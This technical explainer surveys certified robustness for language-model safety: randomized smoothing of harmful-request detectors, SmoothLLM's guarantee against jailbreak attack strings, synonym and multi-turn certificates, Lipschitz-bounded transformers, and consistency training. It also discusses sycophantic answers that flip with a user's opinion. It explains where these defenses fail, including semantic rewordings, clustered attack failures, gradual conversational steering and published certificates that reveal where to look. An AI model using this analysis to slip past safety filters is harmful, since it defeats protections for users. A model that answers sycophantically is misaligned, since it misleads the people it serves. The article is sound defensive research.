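If a model fails on a share p of wordings, the chance that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can take as an upper bound, with 95% confidence, the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if n draws produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 300 draws, that is about 1%. A bound of one in a million needs about 3 million draws without a failure, or five weeks at one reply per second. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

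The bound applies only to wordings drawn from the same source as those tested. Testing 300 random typing errors, for example, shows little about how the model responds to paraphrases. If the tester draws one wording for each of 300 different requests, the bound covers only the average across requests.

Random sampling is a poor way to rule out a single bad wording. Replacing two characters in a 100-character prompt gives about 44 million variants. If the model gives harmful help on exactly one of them, a tester would need about 130 million random draws for a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many as checking every variant would take. Replacing three characters gives about 134 billion variants, and a certificate has to cover all of them without running them.

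### How randomized smoothing works

Proving this directly for a large language model is impractical, so researchers prove it for an average. In randomized smoothing, software makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs a model on each, and averages or votes over the results. Chen and colleagues apply this to a safety detector, a language model that labels a request safe or unsafe before another model answers it. Let f(z) be 1 if the detector flags text z as unsafe and 0 if it doesn't. The smoothed detector is

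$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}[f(z)]$$

where z is a random edit of the request x. In other words, g(x) is the share of altered copies that the detector flags. The system raises an alarm if g(x) reaches a threshold τ. A certificate for d edits is a proof that g stays at or above τ for every prompt within d edits of x.

The proof works because two similar prompts share some of their altered copies. Suppose the software masks each token with probability β, and an attacker has changed d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the software masks all d of them, and what remains is identical to a masked copy of the original. This gives

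$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d)$$

For example, let β be 10% and suppose the detector flags 95% of the original's copies. If the attacker changes one token, the two prompts share 10% of their copies. In the worst case, the detector flags all of the original's other copies and none of the changed prompt's. Those other copies account for 90 of the 95 percentage points. The remaining 5 must come from shared copies, so g is at least 5% for the changed prompt. If the attacker changes two tokens, the prompts share only 1% of their copies. All 95 points could then come from the other 99%, so there is no longer any guarantee.

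Chen and colleagues also replace tokens with random ones instead of masking them. This makes the counting more complicated, but the idea is the same. The software uses only the rate at which the detector flags copies of the original, and calculates the guarantee for the least favourable detector with that rate, one that mostly flags copies that rarely arise from the changed prompt. They prove that no method using only this rate can give a stronger guarantee. A better certificate would need information about the detector itself, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

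### A radius of two tokens

Chen and colleagues certified detectors on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each detector was an ordinary language model prompted to give a one-word verdict. Another model tried to repair each altered copy before the detector read it. The table gives the average certified radius, in tokens for the first two kinds of alteration and in characters for the third.

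| Alteration | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens masked | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Tokens replaced | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Characters replaced | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

A detector's radius has a ceiling because changing enough tokens can make a harmful request harmless. For each request, Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would leave nothing harmful. If that set has three tokens, a detector that judges correctly cannot keep its verdict through every change of three tokens, so its radius is at most two. GPT-4o's average radius of 2.02 is close to the ceiling of 2.12, but that ceiling depends on the researchers' own marking, which no second group checked.

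An ordinary paraphrase changes far more than two tokens. "Tell me how to pick a lock" and "Explain the steps for picking a lock" both have seven words, but only the last two match. The certificate also covers only substitutions, not insertions or deletions. Adding "Please" to the front of a request shifts every later token by one place, so nearly all of them differ when the prompts are compared position by position. A radius of two tokens covers a couple of typing errors or synonyms, if they don't change the number of tokens.

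Even this radius depends on setting the alarm threshold τ extremely low, at 0.0046%, so that the system raises an alarm if the detector flags just one in about 22,000 altered copies. Chen and colleagues recalculated the radii for three of the detectors with higher thresholds. The average radius for replaced tokens fell from 1.63 to 1.11 at a threshold of 0.1%, to 0.79 at 1% and to zero at 10%.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold with the 99% version of the rule of three. They took a set of harmless chat questions and made 100,000 altered copies of each. If the detector flags none of a question's copies, its false-alarm rate on that question is below 4.6/100,000, or 0.0046%, with 99% confidence. Because they used the same questions to choose the threshold, the result is not an independent estimate of how often the system would block harmless requests.

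Longer requests can have larger radii. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times and replaced tokens with probability 25%, the average radius for Llama-3-8B rose from 1.06 to 6.62 tokens. The ceiling rose much more, from 2.12 to 14.60, because random alterations are more likely to change some of the important words when there are more of them. Most long prompts also don't just repeat the same text.

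### SmoothLLM and brittle attacks

Smoothing can also act on the model's replies. *SmoothLLM* (2023) introduced a method that makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's reply to every copy. A classifier marks each reply as unsafe compliance or not, and the user receives one of the replies from the majority group. If most of the replies are unsafe, the user gets an unsafe one.

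The method's guarantee covers a prompt made up of a harmful request and an attack string, which is a set of extra characters that an attacker adds to prevent a refusal. It assumes that the string stops working once at least k of its characters change. A randomly altered copy of the prompt is then at least as likely to be safe as it is to have k or more changed characters inside the string.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this premise on two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, and found that it was too strict. As more characters changed, attacks succeeded less and less often, but their success rate did not drop to zero. Their revised guarantee lets a fraction ε of copies remain unsafe after k or more changes. Let X be the number of changes in a copy that fall inside the attack string. The probability α that one copy gets a safe reply satisfies

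$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,P(X \ge k)$$

If the prompt has L characters, s of them in the attack string, and the software changes c characters in total, the probability of exactly i changes inside the string is

$$P(X = i) = \frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{L-s}{c-i}}{\binom{L}{c}}$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a company wants a 95% chance of a safe reply. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the software changes 24. On average, 10 of the changes fall in the string. They set k to 6 and ε to 0.05. The probability of at least six changes in the string is 97.8%, so

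$$\alpha \ge 0.95 \times 0.978 \approx 0.93$$

One copy is therefore not quite enough. With three copies, the probability that at least two are safe is

$$\alpha^3 + 3\alpha^2(1-\alpha) \approx 0.986$$

Three votes already exceed the target of 95%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten, which their formula does not require.

The weak point is ε. They chose k by fitting a curve to the success rate of one known kind of attack on Llama 2:

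$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

The rate falls to 5% at about 5.5 changed characters, which rounds up to 6. But the curve never goes below 1.3%, however many characters change. When the software altered one consecutive block instead, the fitted curve fell more slowly and reached 5% only after about 28 changes. The example allows only 24, so it would have had no guarantee at that value of ε.

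Voting also helps only if the surviving 5% is spread evenly across attack strings. The fitted curve is an average over many strings, while the formula requires a value of ε that holds for the particular string in the prompt. Suppose 5% of strings keep working however the software changes them and the rest always fail after six changes. The vote would then fail on every string that keeps working, and the chance of a safe reply would stay just below 95% however many copies were used. Zhou and colleagues found that failures cluster in this way when people reword harmful requests, so it would be risky to assume that they don't cluster here.

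SmoothLLM relies on the attack being brittle, so that changing a few characters in an odd string can change the model's response. The same sensitivity makes benchmark scores unreliable. A harmful request in plain language has no such string. Changing one character in ten leaves most sentences readable, so a model that helps with the original will probably help with most of the copies, and the vote will return the unsafe reply. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that an attack that works through meaning would need a higher k for the same ε. They also assume that the attacker cannot adapt to the random changes, and they estimate ε from past attacks, so their values may not hold for new ones.

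### Certificates for synonyms

Counting synonym swaps instead of arbitrary token changes is closer to how people reword a sentence. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) hides some of the words in an input and fills the gaps with similar words from a synonym dictionary and other sources. It compares the resulting sentences by embedding, keeps the largest group with similar meanings, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. For GPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for labelling film reviews as positive or negative, 3.51 for sorting news stories by topic, and 1.16 for GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

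These certificates cover labels and numerical answers, not refusals, and the radii are still only a few words. The method first shortens each input to the words that a language model ranks as most important, then measures the radius on the shortened version. Changing one word in the full text could alter which words are kept, and the certificate doesn't cover that step.

The proof also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that if the software hides every word in which two inputs differ, it will fill the gaps identically in both. That is true if the new words depend only on the visible text, but a synonym normally depends on the word it replaces. The bound contains a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that represents how stable the answers are after the gaps are filled. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, so a reader needs evidence that the chosen value holds for the model in question.

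### Certificates for conversations

Even a strong guarantee for a single message weakens over several turns. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, then k turns are all safe with probability at least pᵏ. At 95% per turn, this lower bound falls to about 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to slow this decline. They group conversations by embedding, then separately bound the probability that a conversation stays safe within its group and the probability that it stays safe when it moves to another. If moves between groups are rare, the resulting bound can be better than one that assumes every turn is as risky as the worst. They also estimate how often a safe conversation keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory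 after one more turn. The table gives their lower bounds on the probability that every turn is safe, and the share of test conversations that stayed safe under small edits.

| Model | Turns | Worst turn multiplied | Liu and colleagues' bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 8% | 13% | 49% |
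| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 30% |

The method improves on simple multiplication, but guaranteeing at least a 32% chance of getting through ten turns safely is not enough to justify trusting a chatbot. The proof also covers only about five character edits per turn, while someone who steers a conversation gradually towards a harmful subject will write whole sentences. Liu and colleagues found that safety stayed above the bound under that kind of attack too, but the proof does not cover it.

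The theorem assumes worst-case probabilities, while the experiment estimates them from 100 samples per group. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 draws supports a safe rate of only about 97%, which comes to 74% over ten turns. Testing 100 random edits also can't establish what happens under the worst edit. These bounds are therefore closer to bounds on the safe rate than to certificates. By default, the experiment also judged safety by looking for refusal phrases and unsafe keywords, so some of its labels may be wrong.

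### From "certified" to "will refuse"

Several other conditions would have to hold before GPT-4o's certified radius of 2.02 tokens could justify the claim that a system will refuse a harmful request.

The **distance** would have to match the changes that matter. A larger radius is not always better, because a few tokens can remove the harm from a request. Chen and colleagues point out that adding "Do not answer this" to a harmful question arguably makes it harmless. In another of their experiments, software altered only the text after the first ten tokens of a request. When it altered every later token, the certified radius became infinite, because the detector could no longer detect anything an attacker might change there, or any innocent explanation.

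When GPT-4o repaired the masked text for the Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius rose to 2.76 tokens, above the estimated ceiling of 2.12. If the ceiling is right, the certificate guarantees excessive invariance, because the detector must keep flagging some prompts whose harmful content is gone. GPT-4o can apparently guess a harmful request from the surrounding words and put it back.

The detector would also have to be right about the original request. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the label is correct. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label, which can be certified everywhere. A certificate for an incoming prompt also cannot show whether an attacker has already altered it. If the detector has wrongly labelled the prompt safe, the certificate may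 only show that the wrong label is stable.

All 50 AdvBench requests reached the alarm threshold in the detectors that Chen and colleagues examined request by request, but these requests are mostly short and blunt. The detector was instructed to label a request safe if the harm was unclear, which reduces false alarms. A request that hides its purpose might therefore never reach the threshold, in which case it would have no certified radius.

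The guarantee would hold only if the system in use were the smoothed one. The proof applies to an average over altered copies of a prompt, not to GPT-4o reading the prompt once or to the model that writes the reply. The alarm can depend on one flagged copy in 22,000. At that rate, the system would need to check about 65,000 copies of every incoming prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged copy. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request for their certificates, and their experiments took about two weeks in total on eight high-end graphics processors.

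Because the estimate of g comes from samples, each certificate also has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. Each new request needs its own certificate, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 is wrong could be as high as 39%. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted people, because attackers can use published ones to learn where to look.

The last condition is that the system stays useful. Smoothing a separate detector doesn't change the main model's replies, so the biggest risk is that the detector blocks harmless requests. SmoothLLM does affect the replies, because the user receives an answer to an altered copy of the prompt. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, every copy has 24 wrong characters out of 240, which could ruin a question about computer code or a sum with several numbers.

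*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) found that random character changes reduced ordinary performance too much for the protection they provided, so it replaced them with changes that preserve meaning. This should do less damage to harmless prompts, but it makes a certificate harder to prove. With random masking, we can calculate how many altered copies two prompts share, but there is no comparable formula for a language model's paraphrases.

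Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, appear to avoid the trade-off. Their software makes copies of a request, hides some of the tokens in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's verdicts. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to handle missing tokens, and report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens with 70% of the tokens visible. But the condition in their theorem does not match the one in its proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the edited tokens. The proof requires the winning verdict's share of the copies to exceed the other's by more than 2(1 − ρ), while the theorem requires a margin of only 1 − 2ρ.

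The difference between the two shares cannot exceed 1, so the proof works only if ρ is above 50%. With 70% of tokens visible, a single edited token stays hidden in only 30% of copies. The proof therefore does not certify even one edit, and the reported radii are not valid guarantees. The paper's accuracy measurements are still useful for showing how much accuracy would be lost with a valid certificate of this kind. The table lists MMLU accuracy alongside the maximum number of edits the proof could certify in a long prompt if every copy got the same verdict.

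| Tokens visible | Accuracy on MMLU | Most edits the proof could certify |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.9% | 0 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 0 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 1 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 3 |
| 10% | 34.2% | 6 |

A certificate covering six edits would require hiding nine in every ten tokens. With that many hidden, the model answers only about a third of the questions correctly, on a test where guessing would get a quarter right.

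## Limiting how fast a network's output can change

Randomized smoothing certifies a detector without knowing how fast its output can change. A limit on that speed would give a certificate more directly. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

$$|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le K \cdot d(x_1, x_2)$$

holds for every pair of inputs, where d is the distance between them. If K is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. Any number that satisfies the inequality is a Lipschitz bound, and the constant is the smallest such bound.

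The Lipschitz constant of a smooth function equals its steepest slope. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap z between two logits into a probability. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that its constant is 1/4, correcting an earlier paper that gave 1. Widening the gap by 0.4 can therefore raise the probability by at most 10 percentage points. Widening it from 1 to 1.4 raises the probability by 7 points, from 73% to 80%, because the slope there is lower than at 0, where the two options are tied.

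A limit on how much one edit can change a classifier's scores can be used to certify that its label won't change. Dividing the top label's lead by that limit shows how many edits the label is guaranteed to withstand. Suppose the top label leads the next by 7 points, and each edit can change that lead by at most 2. Three edits can remove at most 6 points, so no three edits can change the label.

### Distance between vectors and distance in edits

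The definition needs a measure of distance, and text has no obvious one. An image's brightness can change by any amount, however small, but a prompt can't change by less than one token.

Researchers can measure distance inside the network instead. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors layer by layer. These vectors, called hidden states, can vary continuously, so the network's output has a slope with respect to them. However, most small changes to a hidden state don't correspond to any text a person could type.

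The alternative is to count edits, using the edit distance (Levenshtein distance) introduced earlier. People change prompts by editing them, so this measure fits what they do, but ordinary calculus doesn't apply to it. To turn a limit on how fast the output changes with the vectors into a guarantee about edits, researchers also need to know how far one edit can move the vectors.

### How a small difference reaches the answer

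Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use distances between vectors to explain why equivalent prompts get different answers. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two prompts produce at some layer, and let y be the token for the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line near one point, gives

$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla \log p(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

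The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which contains the slope in every direction. The change in the answer's log probability is roughly the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the hidden states. As long as the straight-line approximation holds, the change can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of that difference.

For example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 40 apart, the log probability can change by up to 2, which multiplies or divides the probability by about 7.4. The change is this large only if the difference between the hidden states is parallel to the gradient. If the difference's component along the gradient is only a tenth of its length, the log probability changes by 0.2 and the probability by about a fifth. If the difference is at right angles to the gradient, the answer's probability barely changes, however far apart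 the hidden states are.

Liu and Chu measured both the gradient and the distance between equivalent prompts in 11 open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, each with at most 4 billion parameters. They put 500 items from each of several datasets into 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the product of the two rose through the layers, as it did in the other models.

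In most of the models, typing errors moved the hidden states the most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by synonyms for one to three words. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a typing error breaks a word into different tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

The paper also tries to show that the distance between hidden states causes the sensitivity. Partway through processing one prompt, the researchers replaced its hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the right answer normally differed by 2.49 between equivalent prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the layers cut this difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, a factor of about 2.

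This is weaker evidence than it looks. Copying one prompt's internal state into another necessarily makes the outputs more alike, and copying it at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can diverge. Copying the whole state would have made the outputs identical, so the remaining gap suggests that the swap covered only part of it. The experiment confirms that the difference between the prompts passes through the hidden states, but this must be true in any transformer.

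Some of the 2.49 may also come from the templates. Several end with "Answer:", but others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation. Probabilities measured at that point have the same weakness Hua and colleagues found in the usual scoring of multiple-choice tests.

The formula is still useful for seeing what could go wrong. But the product of the two lengths is not a Lipschitz bound, because it uses the gradient at one point and drops the higher-order terms of the expansion. The gradient could change a great deal over a distance of 70. Liu and Chu accept that the straight-line approximation may introduce errors.

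### Whether equivalent prompts lie close together

Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, while image classifiers gather pictures of the same kind together. But the two measurements are not comparable, because they scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring and used raw distances for the language models. If two vectors both become ten times longer and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also grows tenfold. Part of the increase from 0 to 70 could therefore come from longer vectors.

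The results differ with a measure that ignores scale. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) collected paraphrase pairs such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They checked whether sentences that are nearest neighbours among the originals are also near neighbours among the paraphrases. In DeepSeek-V3, the match was poor in the early layers, where differences in wording and word order dominate, strong in the middle layers, and clearly weaker again only at the last layer. Two smaller models showed similar patterns.

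This test compares how two sets of sentences are arranged, so it doesn't directly measure the distance between a sentence and its paraphrase. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) measures that distance. It compares each question with a paraphrase and with a question that has almost the same wording but asks about something else. The paraphrases shared fewer words with the original question, but their hidden states were closer to the original's.

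Equivalent prompts therefore seem to lie closer together than prompts with different meanings, though not at the same point. The remaining difference between them can still change the answer if two answers are almost tied and enough of the difference lies along the gradient.

### Transformers trained under a limit

One remedy is to design the network so that its slope stays small. Attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from the others, makes this difficult in standard transformers. Its weights depend on products of vectors, so it can become steeper as the vectors get longer. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that its slope has no finite upper limit if the vectors can be of any length. Longer prompts also make attention steeper. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) found that, on real text, the maximum slope near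 a given input grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens, so it about doubles when the text becomes 16 times longer.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built transformers with a finite bound on how fast their output can change. They rescaled attention and, after every training step, capped how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. A standard transformer also adds each layer's output to its input, so even if each layer has a maximum slope of 1, the network's maximum slope can double at every layer and pass a million after 20 layers. They replaced this sum with a weighted average, which keeps the maximum slope at 1 as long as the vectors stay short.

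They tested models with 145 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on predicting the next token of internet text.

| Lipschitz bound | Training text (billions of tokens) | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | 0.7 | 39.4% |

With a bound of 10, the model correctly predicted only about half as many tokens as the ordinary one. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ and use four times as much training text. They did better on the much easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, where a small transformer with a bound below 2 got 60% of tokens right.

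A bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives no practical guarantee. To ensure that the output changes by no more than 0.1, two inputs would have to be within 10⁻²⁶⁵ of each other, and the smallest positive number that a standard 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Even a bound of 10 is of little help when a prompt is edited. Training capped each token's starting vector at length 1, so swapping one token could move its vector by up to 2 and the logits by up to 20. If the gap between two logits changed by 20, the odds between the two tokens would change by a factor of almost 500 million.

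### Why an enormous bound does not mean a steep network

The bound is calculated by multiplying together the worst cases of every layer. When one function feeds another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their two constants. It can be far smaller, because the input change that the first function amplifies most need not produce the change that the second amplifies most.

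Suppose one layer doubles a vector's horizontal part and halves its vertical part, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product of their constants is 4. But together the layers return every vector unchanged, so their true combined constant is 1. With 50 such pairs, the product is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, while the true constant is still 1.

Real networks also seem to be far from their worst case. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in Newhouse and colleagues' model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the product of the layers' bounds for ResNet50, an image classifier, was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope at any of the images they sampled. In a toy network small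 enough to check densely, the steepest slope they found was 144. The estimate from slopes at the training points was 136, much closer than the 389 from the product over layers.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, measured slopes in the language model LLaMA-2-7B. On one stretch of text, the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to a token's starting vector was below 0.02 for nearly every token, with a few sharp spikes. The Lipschitz constant depends on these spikes because it describes the worst case. A typical slope better describes the model's everyday behaviour.

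Slopes measured at sampled points cannot replace the bound in a certificate, because the network could be steeper somewhere between them. Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable for large networks, so researchers must choose between a proven upper bound that is far too high and a realistic estimate with no guarantee.

### Classifiers that are smooth in edits

Smaller networks can have a useful limit even when changes to the text are counted in edits. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained text classifiers that read one character at a time through a single convolutional layer, which slides a short window along the text. They calculated how much each layer could magnify an edit and divided that layer's output by that amount. The resulting classifier is 1-Lipschitz, which here means the lead of one label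 over another changes by at most 1 for every character inserted, deleted or replaced. The certified radius is the lead rounded down, so if the lead is 2.4, no two edits can change the predicted label.

The table gives the percentage of texts that a classifier labels correctly, first as written and then under edits. For single edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also check every possible variant, which shows how many texts the certificate misses.

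| Task | As written | Correct after every possible single edit | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 70.0 | 48.8 | 14.6 | 0.7 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 60.6 | 46.7 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 71.3 |

Computing the certificate takes about 0.01 seconds or less per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check on AG-News. The certificate also covers insertions and deletions, which the smoothed detectors in the previous section did not. But outside Fake-News, it fails to certify many texts whose classification no single edit can change, so the bound is loose even with one convolutional layer.

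The limit also reduces accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, similar classifiers scored 86% to 89% without the limit and 63% to 67% with it. Always giving the same label would score about 56%. The classifiers without the limit had bounds between 129 and 2,850, and none of their answers could be certified.

None of this applies to chatbots yet. The proof doesn't cover transformers, and someone would also have to work out how much a single edit to the prompt can change the tokenizer's output.

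### A theory of 1-Lipschitz transformers

In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) studied what a transformer can represent in principle if its output can change only at a limited rate. Their design takes a query (the vector for one token) and a context (the collection of vectors for all the tokens). If only the query changes, the output changes by no more than the query does. If only the context changes, the output changes by at most C times the distance between the two contexts, where C is chosen in advance. They prove that such transformers can approximate, as closely as desired, any function that obeys both limits and outputs a single number.

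The theorem therefore shows that the design rules out only what the limits themselves rule out, but it doesn't show that any language task obeys those limits. The proof also requires settings in each layer that are hard to certify in practice, and Furuya and colleagues did not train a language model.

The distance between two contexts is the average distance that the vectors in one would have to move to match the other, so replacing one token in 1,000 by another a distance of 1 away moves the context by at most 0.001. For that replacement to change the output from 1 to 0, C has to be at least 1,000. With a fixed C, a single word can change the output less as the prompt gets longer. That may be fine for identifying the topic of a document, but not for following an instruction that depends on one word.

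### The conflict with correctness

Looser requirements or better proofs would not remove the main difficulty, which lies in language itself. Suppose a prompt says "The bridge is now open" and asks whether a lorry can cross. Changing one letter gives "The bridge is not open". If a good model gives "yes" a probability of 99% for the first prompt and 1% for the second, then

$$K \ge \frac{|0.99 - 0.01|}{1} = 0.98 \text{ per edit}$$

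We get the same result if we count edits in tokens, because inserting "not" adds only one token. A probability can't change by more than 1, so even the most erratic model has a constant of at most 1 per edit. A model that handles "not" correctly therefore has a constant almost as large as one that answers at random.

Limiting the constant to 0.1 would keep the two probabilities within 10 percentage points of each other. The model could then do no better than 55% for the open bridge and 45% for the closed one. It would give the correct answer the higher probability each time, but if it sampled its answer at temperature 1, it would be wrong 45% of the time.

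Rescaling a classifier's scores doesn't avoid the problem. Dividing them all by ten makes its constant ten times smaller, but the top score's lead over the others shrinks by the same factor, so every certified radius stays the same. If two prompts are one edit apart and need different answers, a model that gets both right has a certified radius of zero at each. The ceiling of about two tokens that Chen and colleagues estimated for harmful requests has the same cause, since a few changes can make such a request harmless.

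How often a small change to the input changes the right answer depends on the task. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, 2021) measures a task's sensitivity by counting the separate parts of an input that could each change the right answer if altered alone. The count was higher for GLUE, a set of harder language tests, than for simple text classification. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, is an extreme case because changing any digit reverses the answer.

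Transformers are already hard to train on tasks where changing one symbol changes the answer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that they can represent highly sensitive functions, but that on long inputs a tiny change to the weights tends to make such a model much less sensitive. Training therefore rarely settles on these solutions. A model can thus be too sensitive to a colon and not sensitive enough to a digit, and a uniform limit would make it even less sensitive to the digit.

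A classifier can be both smooth and accurate when inputs with different answers are far apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes are separated by a distance r, an accurate classifier exists whose Lipschitz constant near each example is 1/r. Two prompts with different answers can be only one edit apart. Their hidden states could be much further apart if the early layers mapped "now open" and "not open" to distant points and paraphrases to nearby ones. The later layers could then be smooth, but the early ones would have to be steep wherever one edit changes the meaning.

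*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) raises the possibility that a sentence's vectors stay close together with and without "not". If the early layers fail to separate the two versions and the later layers are smooth, the network would have to answer both almost alike, which is excessive invariance.

It is better to limit the change only between prompts that mean the same thing and let the model's answer change freely between other prompts. In Liu and Chu's formula, this means making the difference between equivalent prompts smaller, or closer to perpendicular to the gradient, without reducing the model's sensitivity in every direction. No formula can list all the prompts that share a meaning, so developers have to supply examples, as they do when they train a model on paired wordings.

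## Training a model to respond alike to different wordings

Consistency training rewards a model for responding alike to different wordings of the same prompt. Since some steadiness comes with competence anyway, training for it separately makes sense only if four premises hold:

1. Developers can specify steadiness without knowing the right answers.
2. They can increase it without losing accuracy.
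3. The gain carries over to wordings that the model did not see in training.
4. The training does not produce excessive invariance.

### Specifying steadiness without an answer key

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for directly training models to respond consistently. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can miss faults that appear only across responses to related prompts. A sycophantic answer can look reasonable until the same model gives the opposite answer to a user with the opposite opinion.

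Their remedy is to score responses together. Let x₁ and x₂ be two prompts and y₁ and y₂ the model's responses. For rewordings, the score φ is −1 if the prompts mean the same but the responses do not, and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, J is an ordinary training objective, such as imitating good answers, and λ sets how much agreement counts.

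The score φ does not depend on the right answer, which supports the first premise, but someone still has to know that the two prompts mean the same thing. Pres and colleagues suggest using a judge model, and argue that checking whether two responses agree is much easier than writing consistent ones. But judge models make mistakes about equivalence, as Tran's did with the two questions about the capital of France. Such a mistake produces one false flip in a test, while in training it teaches the model to ignore a real difference.

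The question about the planet with the shortest day shows why agreement is not enough. Suppose Jupiter (correct) and Saturn are the only answers the model considers, and it picks Jupiter with probability a = 60% in wording A and b = 30% in wording B. The chance that its two answers agree is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46$$

Agreement reaches 100% whether the model always answers Jupiter or always answers Saturn. The slope is 2b − 1 = −0.4 for a and 2a − 1 = 0.2 for b, so training that follows it lowers a twice as fast as it raises b. Once a drops below 50%, both fall until the model answers Saturn every time. Agreement is then 100%, but average accuracy has fallen from 45% to zero. Pres and colleagues keep J in the objective to prevent this.

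### Five ways to train for agreement

The simplest method is to mix paraphrases into the training data. If y* is the right answer and x₁ to x_k are k wordings of one item, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{w=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x_w)$$

This needs right answers, so it does not rely on the first premise at all.

A second method adds a penalty for divergence between the model's output distributions. If p and q are the distributions for two wordings and m is their average, the usual penalty is λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

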